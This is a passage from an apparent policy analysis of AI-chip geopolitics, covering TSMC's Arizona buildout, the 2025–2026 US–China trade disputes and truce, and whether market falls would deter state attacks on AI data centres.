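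Chips alone are a poor reason for the United States to defend Taiwan, though it may have other reasons, such as its credibility with allies. Bloomberg Economics estimates that the United States would lose 3.2 per cent of its output in a blockade and 6.6 per cent in a war, before counting any deaths. If the Semiconductor Industry Association's estimate of 11 per cent is closer to the truth, losing the chips would reduce output more than the war in Bloomberg's estimate. But that would favour fighting only if it saved the factories, and it probably wouldn't. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to industrial sites, and Bloomberg Economics thinks that damage to the chip plants may be unavoidable even with precise weapons.

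In 2021 the political scientists Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested that Taiwan and the United States threaten to destroy Taiwan's chip factories if China invaded, so that China could not use them. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, objected that destroying them would halt manufacturing around the world. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, replies that an invasion would already have done enormous damage to Taiwan and the world economy. He adds that her objection implies the United States would keep buying advanced chips from an occupied Taiwan, which would lead China to believe it could invade and keep its customers.

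McKinney's reply works well if China wants the factories, but if China mainly wants to deprive American AI developers of chips, destroying them would achieve that aim. Disabling the factories remotely has the same drawback. However, a threat to do so may be more credible than a threat to bomb them, and engineers might be able to reverse the damage if the invasion failed.

### What changes as TSMC builds in Arizona

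The American government wants to reduce the danger by moving production to the United States. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wants to move about 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip manufacturing there. Under a trade agreement announced in January 2026, the United States capped its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 per cent in return for large investments. HotHardware's *TSMC May Build 12 Arizona Chip Fabs And 4 Packaging Plants* reports that TSMC pledged at least $250 billion in direct investment and another $250 billion in financing and credit guarantees. TechSpot attributes the guarantees to Taiwan, which is more plausible, and puts the companies' additional investment at around $150 billion.

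TSMC now plans to spend $265 billion in the United States, including on ten chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre in Arizona. President Trump attended a groundbreaking for the fifth phase on 4 December 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) reports that the company is also considering a $22.6 billion factory in Texas.

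Most of the new American chipmaking capacity will arrive slowly. TSMC's first Arizona factory makes 4-nanometre chips, and the second should start mass production in the third quarter of 2027. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Monica Chen, 2026) reports that the third will receive its equipment from September 2027. Jacobs, in *Apple is quietly assembling a US chip supply chain*, does not expect Arizona to produce 2-nanometre chips until around 2030, though TSMC already makes them in Taiwan. TechSpot expects all chipmakers' projects together to raise American capacity by about half by 2030, but the country would still make only about 10 per cent of the world's chips. TSMC is also expanding faster at home than abroad, with 13 new factories and packaging plants planned in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six elsewhere.

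Packaging is the more urgent problem for AI chips. When TSMC's Arizona factory produced some of its first GB300 processors for Nvidia in July 2026, the company still had to fly them to Taiwan for packaging (Saleem, 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*). A blockade would therefore also stop AI chips made in America. The packaging company Amkor plans to start production at its own Arizona plant in early 2028, and TSMC intends to offer its main packaging methods in the state by 2029 (聯合新聞網, *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠*). The two companies have signed a ten-year agreement to expand packaging there, which Joseph Chen describes as a step towards a more complete American supply chain (2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*).

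| Stage in Arizona | Expected start |
|---|---|
| 4-nanometre chips | since late 2024 |
| Second factory | third quarter of 2027 |
| Packaging by Amkor | early 2028 |
| Packaging by TSMC | by 2029 |
| 2-nanometre chips | around 2030 |

If these dates hold, from about 2028 the United States could make finished AI processors without sending them to Taiwan, though not many at first and not of the newest generation. It would still need memory chips from South Korea, whose ports might also close in a war over Taiwan.

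Researchers disagree about how moving chip production out of Taiwan will affect deterrence. Pham and Scholten fear that once the United States can manage without Taiwan's factories, it will be less willing to defend the island. They also think that export controls and American subsidies encourage China to become self-sufficient in chips, which would leave it with less to lose from a war. Each side's attempt to protect itself would make war more likely. They accept a TSMC factory in Arizona as a sensible hedge but oppose reproducing the whole supply chain in the United States.

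Goldstein has almost the opposite worry. He thinks TSMC's investment may come to look like a large bribe, which gives the United States an economic interest in protecting Taiwan and could drag it into a war. Both worries could be right at different times. While the Arizona plants depend on packaging and research in Taiwan, a war there would idle them too, so their owners and workers would want Washington to prevent it. That interest fades once the plants can operate without Taiwan.

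Pham and Scholten's case against export controls and self-sufficiency depends, as they acknowledge, on when war is most likely. Preserving the ties that keep China cautious makes sense if the danger is spread over several decades, but a technological lead now may be more valuable if the danger is greatest in the next few years. They prefer the first view, partly because the wish for unification will probably outlast the present tensions. But an American government that expected superintelligence by 2030 would be unlikely to accept a policy whose benefits would come in the 2040s.

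Moving chip production out of Taiwan would weaken the shield, but it would also weaken one motive for attack. If American developers could get enough chips from Arizona, China could no longer halt their progress by blockading Taiwan. It would have to sabotage factories on American soil secretly or attack them openly, with a far greater risk of nuclear war. The years before the move is complete may be the most dangerous, because the United States will still depend on Taiwan and China will know that this dependence is about to end. In Copeland's theory, a state is tempted to act early when it expects to lose trade it needs. China would instead expect to lose leverage over the United States, but the temptation is much the same.

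## What did the US–China trade disputes of 2025 show?

In 2025 the United States and China each restricted trade to try to force the other to give way, and both dropped or suspended most of their harshest measures within weeks or months. The disputes are the best recent evidence of how the two governments behave when economic ties make a confrontation economically damaging. But neither side used force, so the disputes are better evidence about economic retaliation than about attacks on AI infrastructure.

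### From the April tariffs to Geneva

By March 2025 President Trump had added 20 percentage points to the tariffs on Chinese goods, saying China did too little to stop the fentanyl trade. On 2 April he announced higher tariffs on most of the world, including another 34 per cent on China. China matched the 34 per cent two days later, and both governments then kept raising tariffs in response to each other. On 9 April, after share and bond prices had fallen, Trump paused the higher tariffs on other countries but raised them again for China. The new American tariffs on most Chinese goods soon reached 145 per cent, and China's on American goods reached 125 per cent.

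On 11 April, soon after announcing the new tariffs, Trump's government exempted smartphones, chips and computers, including data-centre servers, from most of them. Even at the height of the dispute, the United States did not want to make its own AI infrastructure much more expensive.

The tariffs worked almost like an embargo on other goods. In Geneva on 12 May, after about five weeks at the highest rates, the United States cut its new tariffs to 30 per cent and China cut its own to 10 per cent, initially for 90 days. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said afterwards that neither side wanted to cut its ties with the other.

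The tariffs raised prices for American buyers and made them look for other suppliers. According to McKinsey figures in Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief, why firms may not reverse their* (2026), American imports from China fell by about $130 billion in 2025. Suppliers in other countries replaced roughly two-thirds of this, but laptops from South-East Asia cost on average 20 per cent more than those from China had. These figures cover the whole year, so the tariffs that remained after the Geneva agreement caused part of the loss.

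### Magnets for chips

China's most effective measure was an export control rather than a tariff. On 4 April it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, and magnets containing them, to any country. Two of the seven metals, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength in the heat of a car motor. Officials issued licences slowly, and as stocks ran down, factories began to stop. Ford closed an assembly plant in Chicago for a week in May, and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift model in Japan.

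The Geneva deal was supposed to end such restrictions, but both governments soon imposed new ones. In May the American government warned companies around the world that using Huawei's AI chips would break American export controls. China then tightened its licensing of rare earths, according to Kelly and Hirson. The United States retaliated by blocking sales of aircraft parts, chip-design software and ethane, a gas that Chinese factories turn into plastics. China had been buying nearly half of American ethane exports, so the ban left American producers with gas they could not easily sell elsewhere.

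Negotiators met again in London on 9 and 10 June. Featherston finds in *London Calling* that their deal largely restored the Geneva terms and dealt with the main American complaint, the shortage of rare earths. Neither government published the full text. The United States lifted its bans in early July, about five weeks after imposing them. Kelly and Hirson say that China forced Trump to negotiate by withholding rare earths and magnets. This probably explains the London deal better than the Geneva deal, because the worst shortages came after Geneva.

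The bargain also extended to AI chips. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip for Chinese customers, making it just weak enough to comply with earlier American limits. In April the American government stopped the sales anyway by requiring a licence, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In mid-July the company announced that the government would let sales resume. The Sun's *Chips for rare earths is US-China circuit breaker* dates the reversal to May, but Nvidia's announcement implies that the ban lasted about three months. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to the deal on magnets and called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth best" chip.

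American officials had restricted the H20 on national-security grounds, so this is the clearest case in which the need for Chinese goods changed American AI policy. The Sun concludes that the prospect of mutual economic pain deters escalation. But it notes that Beijing didn't have to change any of its licensing rules, which makes the episode look more like successful pressure from China than mutual restraint.

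The United States had given up less than it seemed, since its best chips remained off limits to China. Nvidia hoped to sell up to $5 billion of H20 chips in the following quarter, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them, and Nvidia sold about $50 million.

### The October controls and Nexperia

In September a meeting in Madrid seemed to calm the dispute again. Two weeks later, on 29 September, the American government extended its export blacklist, the Entity List, to any company at least half owned by companies already on it. This "affiliates rule" covered thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. Beijing thought the rule broke the spirit of the talks, according to Chan in *What happened when Trump met Xi*, a collection of comments by Brookings Institution scholars.

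On 9 October China announced much wider controls, which added five more rare earths, battery technology and industrial diamonds, and applied far beyond its borders. *The US-China rare earths deal shows the importance of critical materials* (Nguyen-Tien and Harper, 2025) discusses the "0.1 per cent rule", under which foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence even for goods containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. A $1,000 batch of magnets would have come under the rule if it contained a dollar's worth of the metals. Asia Times points out that China modelled this on American rules, which restrict foreign-made chips if American technology went into them. Chinese officials were to decide case by case on exports meant for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. In principle, they could have slowed the production of AI chips in Taiwan by refusing licences, without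 military action.

The next day Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff from 1 November and new controls on software exports. Share prices fell sharply. Neither his tariff nor the 0.1 per cent rule, which was due on 1 December, took effect.

A dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, was going on at the same time. Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and household appliances. On 30 September the Dutch government took control of its major decisions under an emergency law from 1952, because it feared that the Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. American policy may have contributed. Nexperia's parent was already on the Entity List, so the affiliates rule announced a day earlier also applied to Nexperia.

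On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which package most of its chips. Many of the chips cost only a few cents, but carmakers cannot switch to another supplier without first testing the new chips. By the end of October Honda had stopped a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. China began to grant exemptions in early November, about a month after the ban started, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. The ban also hurt China, because Nexperia's European managers stopped sending silicon wafers to its Chinese factory, and the two halves of the company remained in dispute.

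Honda's Mexican workers had no part in the dispute. If China retaliated in this way for an attack on a data centre, much of the damage could also fall on countries that were not involved in the attack.

### What each side gave up in Busan

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Trump halved the fentanyl tariff, lowering the overall American tariff on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Chine : Washington met en garde ses entreprises contre des risques « accrus »* (2026). He also suspended the affiliates rule. China suspended its October controls for a year, resumed buying American soybeans and promised to do more against fentanyl. Both sides suspended new port fees on each other's ships, as the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* (2025) reports.

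The two governments never fully agreed on what their deal included. The White House claimed that China would effectively eliminate its current and proposed controls on rare earths. China's account was much vaguer, and the licensing requirements it had introduced in April remained in place.

| Measure | Time in force | Main cost to the sender | What the sender got for easing it |
|---|---|---|---|
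| American tariffs of 145% | 5 weeks | dearer imports, falling markets | lower Chinese tariffs |
| Chinese tariffs of 125% | 5 weeks | dearer American goods | lower American tariffs |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | since April 2025 | lost magnet sales | American exports resumed |
| American ban on H20 sales | 3 months | $4.5 billion write-off at Nvidia | more magnets |
| American bans on ethane, aircraft parts and design software | 5 weeks | lost exports | more magnets |
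| American affiliates rule | 6 weeks | Chinese retaliation | suspension of the October controls |
| Chinese ban on Nexperia exports | about a month | disrupted supplies to its own factory | suspension of the Dutch order |
| Chinese 0.1 per cent rule | never | buyers seek other suppliers | suspension of the affiliates rule |
| American extra tariff of 100% | never | falling share prices | suspension of the October controls |

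The right-hand column is a simplification, since negotiators traded several measures at once. But the table suggests that leaders withdrew the measures that hurt their own economies. The only measure in the table still in force is China's licensing of seven rare earths, which does very little harm to China's economy.

### The truce since Busan

The truce has held for more than a year, though both governments have kept adding smaller restrictions. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). This took away his quickest means of pressure. His government has since relied on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it impose tariffs only after an investigation. In July it used this law to put tariffs of 10 to 12.5 per cent on imports from 60 economies over forced labour.

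Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A month later China restricted exports to ten American companies, in response to a longer American blacklist. In July the United States banned imports of foreign-made humanoid robots, and Beijing accused it of trying to suppress Chinese companies. The truce still held, and when Xi came to Washington in September, the two sides extended it from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. They also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

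Each government complains that the other is not fully keeping to their agreement. Bessent said in September that China was buying the 25 million tonnes of soybeans it had promised but not enough other farm products, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). American officials also say China has only partly restored the flow of rare earths.

In mid-November the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry said this violated what the two presidents had agreed, and threatened countermeasures. Yet on 24 November, a few days after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the ministry extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January. According to The Business Times, China imposed that ban in December 2024 in retaliation for earlier American chip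 controls. China now has a similar grievance, but so far it has chosen not to reinstate the ban.

The next day the American government proposed a 20 per cent tariff on most Chinese goods, citing China's excess manufacturing capacity. Steptoe's *USTR Releases Its Preliminary Determination In Its Section 301 Structural Excess Capacity* (2026) calculates that this would add at most 10 percentage points to what importers now pay, because the 20 per cent includes the tariff over forced labour. The rate could rise to 40 per cent if China does not address the American complaints, according to Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026). The South Korean news site iNews24 reports that the higher rate depends on whether the truce is extended. Public hearings do not begin until 25 January, so the tariff looks like a bargaining position for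 the talks before then.

*US tariffs target Chinese 'overcapacity'* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in August that the US government wanted to impose an extra 7.5 per cent tariff before Xi's visit. The government waited until after two summits, perhaps to protect the truce, though the legal procedure may also have taken longer than planned.

Other disputes continue. On 30 November the American government warned companies that six Chinese decrees issued since April had made doing business in China riskier. China could seize information and products from companies that obey American sanctions, and could prevent their managers from leaving the country. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. China will also require licences for exports of certain robots from 29 December, and restrictions on some AI products may follow, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026).

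Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. If they let the truce lapse on 10 January, China could reinstate its October 2025 controls and its suspended 24 per cent tariff on American goods.

### Did mutual harm restrain the two governments?

Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, thinks the truce lasts because neither government could win a contest of economic pressure. In *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026), he borrows a test from Daleep Singh, a former American deputy national security adviser. A country has "escalation dominance" if it supplies something its rival cannot quickly replace and can prevent or tolerate the rival's retaliation. China meets the first condition with rare earths and the United States with chip technology, but neither has escalation dominance by Singh's definition.

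The Chinese economist Qiyuan Xu describes this as "mutually assured economic pain". In *Managing Sino-American interdependence*, Xu (2026) argues that China and the United States are more closely tied than earlier great powers were, because they share production systems and financial markets as well as buying finished goods from each other. He compares these ties to an insurance policy, saying they make a conflict more expensive but do not guarantee peace.

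The events of 2025 support this view in part. Both governments withdrew costly measures three times, and China's mild response to the chip rules of November 2026 is hard to explain unless it feared another round of retaliation. But fear of harm did not stop either government from imposing such measures in the first place. When Trump raised tariffs in April 2025, China's ban on gallium sales to the United States had been in force for four months, so he had good reason to expect further restrictions on minerals. He backed down only after the costs had begun to appear.

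The lesson also did not last long. The affiliates rule came after three rounds of talks and a summer of relative calm. Morrow's theory offers one explanation. If each side knows that the other dreads a new trade war, each may think it can safely take a little more. Or perhaps nobody planned the quarrel. According to Brookings' *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump*, Beijing believed that both leaders had approved an understanding, which the Commerce Department then upset with its new controls. Leaders' restraint does little to prevent disputes if lower-level officials can start them on their own.

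### Economic ties as a weapon

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman see interdependence more as a means of attack than as a restraint. In their theory of weaponised interdependence, newcomers to a global network tend to connect to whichever hub already has the most connections, so a few hubs come to dominate. According to *Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut an adversary out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

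One of their main cases is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 11 attacks, American officials used its records to trace money going to terrorists. In 2012, under pressure from the United States and Europe, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

China's licences for rare earths let officials cut off a buyer, and they also make buyers explain who will use the metals and for what. In 2025 Western companies complained that Chinese officials were asking for details of their products and customers. Those details could show the Chinese government which of a rival's factories depend on a particular Chinese material, and so help anyone planning to disrupt the rival's AI industry.

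*The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 article by Farrell and Newman, treats the London deal as a turning point. The United States had used such chokepoints largely unopposed for two decades, and now it faced the same pressure itself. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a post on his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell quotes their conclusion that Washington was reducing its own threats so that adversaries would not cripple vital parts of its economy.

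Several scholars agree that China came out ahead in the disputes. Chan says Beijing learned that pushing back works, and that export controls on rare earths were twice its most effective leverage. The German Marshall Fund expects Chinese leaders to conclude that escalation worked, because it forced the United States back to the terms of the Madrid meeting. Jonathan Czin, writing in the same collection as Chan, notes that in January 2025 China was already buying American soybeans and had no licensing system for rare earths. In his view, the United States made concessions to recover what it had before the dispute began.

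This account is a little too hard on the United States, which still charged an overall tariff of 47 per cent on Chinese goods after Busan, while China had kept only 10 percentage points of its new tariffs. But China's success weakens the idea that interdependence makes both sides equally cautious. China has twice won concessions by withholding a material, which has taught it to use the tactic again, and it has since applied similar controls to American companies and to robots.

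The harm to both sides still matters in Farrell and Newman's account, in which the United States backed down because China could hurt it, and China accepted a truce because the United States could hurt China. Economic ties gave each government a weapon and a reason to fear the other's. If these ties worked the same way for AI infrastructure, they would make an attack less attractive but also create new causes of conflict.

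### A truce that buys time

Hass thinks both leaders accept the truce because each expects his country's position to improve with time. Trump's team says the United States needs several years to escape its dependence on Chinese rare earths and magnets. China wants that time to learn to make advanced chips and aircraft engines. *Three potential pathways*, a Brookings paper, rates "buy time and build insulation" as the most likely course for the rest of Trump's presidency, ahead of both a lasting improvement and a sharp break.

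The governments' actions since Busan fit this view well. They have avoided the largest measures and settled none of the underlying disputes, while investing heavily in replacements. In September they extended the truce by two months rather than another year, which also suggests that neither wants to be bound for long.

Companies are also moving away from Chinese suppliers, and many will not go back. Mint cites a study of the 2018–19 trade war, which found that American firms exposed to the tariffs were 82 per cent more likely to end a relationship with a Chinese supplier. They took three years on average to find a replacement elsewhere in Asia. A company that has spent that much time and a good deal of money on a new supplier has little reason to drop it when the two presidents make a deal. China may be trying to slow this shift. According to Sky News Arabia, the United States warned on 30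 November that the new Chinese decrees also create risks for companies that try to diversify their suppliers.

If the truce mainly buys time, its restraining effect should fade as each country finds substitutes, which fits Copeland's theory of trade expectations. As of 2026, both governments expect to need each other less by about 2030. Some AI developers expect their systems to become far more powerful over the same period, so economic restraint could be weakest when a rival's AI project looks most alarming.

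### Would leaders also retreat from an armed attack?

Leaders who retreat from a tariff might not retreat from a missile strike, because much more would be at stake. The disputes of 2025 were about trade deficits, fentanyl and technology, and neither government believed that it would lose its independence by compromising. In the invented example, trade mattered less as the feared loss grew. The trade disputes show how leaders act when they fear a modest loss, rather than the enormous one that motivates MAIM.

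Tariffs are also easy to reverse. Trump could raise them, watch what happened and lower them five weeks later. A government that bombs a data centre cannot undo the damage when its own factories start to run out of magnets. Leaders may therefore think harder before they attack. But in 2025 economic losses built up until a government gave way, and losses that build up after a strike would come too late to prevent it and could only discourage further strikes.

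Interviews with former members of the Biden administration give some evidence of what American officials will sacrifice when they do fear a rival's AI. Graham Webster conducted the interviews for WIRED, and Farrell discusses them in his newsletter. The officials knew that restricting chip sales would cost American exporters money and damage relations with China. They accepted this partly because some of them thought that a self-improving AI might be close and that China must not build it first. Farrell guesses that self-improvement was the crucial assumption. If the United States could build a self-improving AI first, it would hardly matter that it had used up its leverage over China.

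This is almost the same belief that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect to drive sabotage, and here it outweighed an economic loss. That loss was far smaller than a war would cause, so the episode does not show that the same officials would have approved an attack. Such beliefs can also change quickly. In August 2025, five months after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Schmidt and Selina Xu wrote that it was uncertain how soon artificial general intelligence could be achieved, and that Silicon Valley had become too fixated on it.

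The truce did not stop the competition in AI either. In July 2025, between the London and Busan talks, the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Before Busan, Trump said he would discuss selling China a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Members of Congress and some of his own officials objected, and the deal did not include them. He later allowed sales of the older H200, but his government went ahead with the November 2026 chip rules days before a summit. Economic pressure got China some good chips but not the best ones. American leaders seem to compromise less as a technology comes closer to deciding the AI race, and a government would consider an attack only when the race was close to being decided.

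Peace between the United States and China during the 2025 trade disputes is very weak evidence that trade prevents war. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and the Toda Peace Institute's *China–US Relations After Trump’s Beijing Visit* stresses that nuclear deterrence continues to stabilise the relationship in the background. There was also no sign that either government was considering an attack in 2025.

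The disputes are better evidence of what would happen after an attack. Mueller doubted that states would retaliate in ways that hurt themselves. In 2025 the US and Chinese governments both did so repeatedly, usually within days, over matters much less serious than the destruction of a data centre. In the invented example, doubt about retaliation made the side issuing the threat more willing to attack. After 2025, a government should doubt retaliation less.

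Cutting off rare earth exports in retaliation could also weaken an attacker's armed forces. According to Fortune's *US-China trade war 90-day pause 70 years in making*, an F-35 fighter contains more than 900 pounds of rare earths and a Virginia-class submarine more than 9,200. If the United States struck a Chinese data centre, it might need to replace weapons in a wider war just as China stopped selling it the materials. Existing stocks would last for a while, so this should worry a government more if it expects a long conflict.

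All of this assumes the victim knows who attacked and is willing to respond. Even a victim that has a good idea who did it may stay quiet to protect its supply of magnets, as the American government reportedly did when it shelved sanctions over Chinese hacking. The truce could then make covert sabotage safer for the attacker.

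## Would a fall in the markets stop a leader from attacking?

President Trump probably paused both tariffs and air strikes partly because share and bond prices were falling, but the prospect of a fall didn't stop him from going to war with Iran in February 2026. Markets therefore seem more likely to shorten an attack, or to shift it away from certain targets, than to prevent it.

### How markets put pressure on a government

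A government that wants to retaliate has to choose its sanctions, which may then take weeks to cause shortages. Investors can react to an attack within minutes, because share prices depend on expected earnings. If they think a factory will run out of magnets in June, they sell the company's shares in April.

Falling share prices hurt voters with pensions and savings, and they hurt rich donors more. Zakrzewski and Birnbaum (2026) report in *How the stock market became Trump's most favored adviser* that most Americans have some money in shares, but the wealthy own a disproportionate amount. They also report that Trump treats the market's reaction as a key measure of success in war, trade and AI policy.

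A fall in bond prices directly raises the government's borrowing costs. A government bond pays a fixed sum, so when investors sell bonds and the price drops, the yield (the return a new buyer gets) rises. The government must then offer a similar rate when it next borrows. An extra 0.3 percentage points on $1 trillion of new debt costs $3 billion a year, and mortgages and company loans usually become more expensive too.

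In most crises these two pressures partly cancel out. Frightened investors sell shares and buy US government bonds, so the president faces angry shareholders but the government can borrow more cheaply. In April 2025, however, investors sold both shares and government bonds.

### Three shocks in 2025

On 3 April 2025, the day after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, companies in the S&P 500 index of large American firms lost $2.4 trillion in value (Reuters, *Wall Street ends with heavy losses*). The index fell about 12 per cent in four days (Fortune, 2025). By 8 April it was 19 per cent below its February peak, and Trump had not changed course.

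The yield on ten-year Treasuries was 4.1 to 4.2 per cent on 2 April, according to The Daily Upside, and briefly dipped below 4 per cent as investors looked for safety. It then rose, reaching 4.51 per cent on 9 April. Trump paused the higher tariffs for most countries that day, and the yield closed at about 4.3 per cent. Share prices recovered all their losses within about a month.

Trump gave several reasons for the pause. He told a reporter that people were getting "yippy" and "a little bit afraid" (PolitiFact). He also said he had been watching the bond market, which he called "very tricky", and that people were getting "a little queasy" (NBC Miami). In his written announcement, he instead cited 75 countries that wanted to negotiate (Benzinga). According to press reports mentioned by Asianet Newsable, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the bond sell-off with him that day, before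 the announcement.

The Harvard economist Jeremy Stein (2025) had little doubt that worries about the bond market drove the decision. Tully (2025), in *Why bond yields, not crashing stocks, were the 'pain point'*, agrees and adds that Trump has long followed the ten-year yield. Trump tolerated falling share prices for a week and gave way only after yields jumped, which supports their view. But he may also have been responding to a week of complaints from rich supporters, as one fund manager suggested at the time.

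The second sell-off came on 10 October 2025, when Trump threatened China with an extra 100 per cent tariff. The S&P 500 fell 2.7 per cent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 3.6 per cent, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2025). Chinese companies' shares fell further, with Alibaba down by as much as 10 per cent and Baidu by over 8 per cent, according to Fortune's *Trump's new China tariff sparks wide sell-off* (2025). This time investors rushed to buy Treasuries, according to Bloomberg's *Stocks Swoon as Trade Jitters Spur Rush to Bonds* (2025), so the bond market did not put pressure on Trump.

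Two days later Trump wrote, "Don't worry about China, it will all be fine!" He said Xi Jinping had "just had a bad moment" and did not mention share prices. Markets rebounded on Monday, but by midweek he was saying the two countries were in a trade war, according to RUSI's *Xi-Trump Pause on Rare-Earths Tariff Shields AI Bubble Temporarily*. The sell-off may have softened his tone for a few days. His decision to drop the tariff at the end of the month probably owed more to China's control of rare earths.

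The third shock, which was the earliest, was caused by a Chinese AI model rather than by government policy. DeepSeek's model seemed to need far less computing power than its American competitors, and Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent on 27 January 2025 as a result. The fall erased $589 billion of the company's value. According to The Edge Singapore, this was the largest one-day loss any company had suffered, and more than double the previous record of $279 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* reported that Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each lost more than 10 per cent.

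Investors took a week to react to DeepSeek's release of the model, and they were worried about chip sales rather than war. But the episode shows that a rival's progress in AI can cause investors large losses, which complicates the idea that the risk of market losses deters attacks. If American investors lose money when a Chinese developer succeeds, they might gain when one fails. Covert sabotage could then raise American share prices, provided nobody discovered it.

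### A war that the president expected to hurt the market

A fall in the markets can deter an attack only if the leader expects it. The war with Iran is the best recent test of this. The United States and Israel attacked in late February 2026, and Trump said the aim was to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. His reasoning resembled that of MAIM, in which a state attacks because it fears what a rival is about to build.

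Trump started the war even though, by his own account, he expected it to make the market fall by 25 per cent. He said in May that he "was OK with that" to prevent a nuclear holocaust, as The New Republic's *Trump Admits He Knows His War Is Unpopular—and Wrecking the Economy* reports. That is a bigger fall than the one that preceded his retreat on tariffs. He was speaking after the event, when it was easy to sound brave, but he had told reporters much the same in March. He called the fall in share prices a very small price to pay and said he had expected worse, according to Verkkouutiset's *Donald Trump*, a Finnish report that cites CBS News.

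Once the fighting began, markets seem to have had more influence. Iran blocked most of the oil leaving the Persian Gulf, and by 20 March Brent crude, the international benchmark, had reached $119 a barrel. Three days later Trump postponed his threatened strikes on Iranian power plants. Zawya's *World markets reverse course, stocks rally as Trump postpones Iran military strikes* reported that oil fell as low as $96 that day. Trump said he postponed the strikes because of productive talks with Iran, but Iranian officials denied that any had taken place. Semafor's *Markets relieved as Trump eases on Iran* cites a Bloomberg report that he was partly trying to calm the markets.

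The economist Jared Bernstein, in *Trump Moves Markets...Again...But He's Got Zero Credibility*, cites a New York Times observation that the ten-year yield had again been close to 4.5 per cent. Trump does not seem to retreat every time the yield reaches that level. It rose above 5.3 per cent in October 2026, partly for reasons unrelated to the war, and the war went on.

In June, Trump said the markets were one reason he made a deal with Iran. He wanted to avoid an "economic catastrophe", he said, and had noticed that shares rose whenever he talked of peace. He also didn't want to be another Herbert Hoover, the president during the crash of 1929, according to Mediaite's *Trump Reveals Why He Agreed to Iran Deal*. Three weeks later he declared the ceasefire "over", though he allowed talks to continue. The S&P 500 fell 1 per cent and oil rose 8 per cent, according to ABC30's *Oil prices rise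 8%, and Dow drops 800 points* (2026).

So the expected losses did not prevent the war. The losses that followed interrupted it without ending it, and may have protected some targets for a time, since strikes on power plants would have made the oil shortage worse. If leaders treated AI infrastructure the same way, they might avoid a commercial data centre that thousands of companies rely on but attack one that trains models for a rival's government.

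### How a strike on data centres could spread

AI companies make up an unusually large part of the American stock market. Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta accounted for 30.8 per cent of the S&P 500 on 2 November 2026, according to finanzen.at's *These 6 Stocks Make Up a Big Share of the S&P 500* (2026). Three days later, the index's technology sector, which excludes Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, made up over 35 per cent of the index, according to CNA's *Tech set to still sway US stock market's course despite AI-driven swoon* (2026).

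The closest precedent for how markets would react to a strike on AI infrastructure is the fall in share prices on 5 November 2026. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and investors feared that state governments would halt the construction of data centres. Analysts at UBS thought about 30 per cent of the capacity due to open in 2028 was at risk. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion of their market value in a day, according to Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026).

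The S&P 500 fell 4.4 per cent on its worst day since April 2025. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* reports that Nvidia fell 9.3 per cent, the chip designer AMD 17.3 per cent and GE Vernova, which supplies power equipment, 7.5 per cent. South Korea's main index lost 5.3 per cent.

A missile strike would destroy far less capacity than UBS had in mind, but investors would have to consider whether other data centres would be hit. The losses might also fall on different companies. A halt to construction mainly hurts suppliers, and Amazon's and Alphabet's shares each fell only 2.2 per cent on 5 November. After a strike, data centre owners would bear the cost of the damage and pay more for insurance, while Nvidia could expect orders for replacement chips. Owners of undamaged data centres could charge more for computing power if customers were still willing to rent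 it.

The table gives three hypothetical cases, which combine the six companies' weight of 30.8 per cent with assumed falls in their shares and in other companies' shares.

| Case | Six technology companies | Other companies | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strike, then calm | −5% | −1% | −2.2% |
| One strike, and fear of more | −10% | −4% | −5.8% |
| Repeated strikes and a trade embargo | −25% | −10% | −14.6% |

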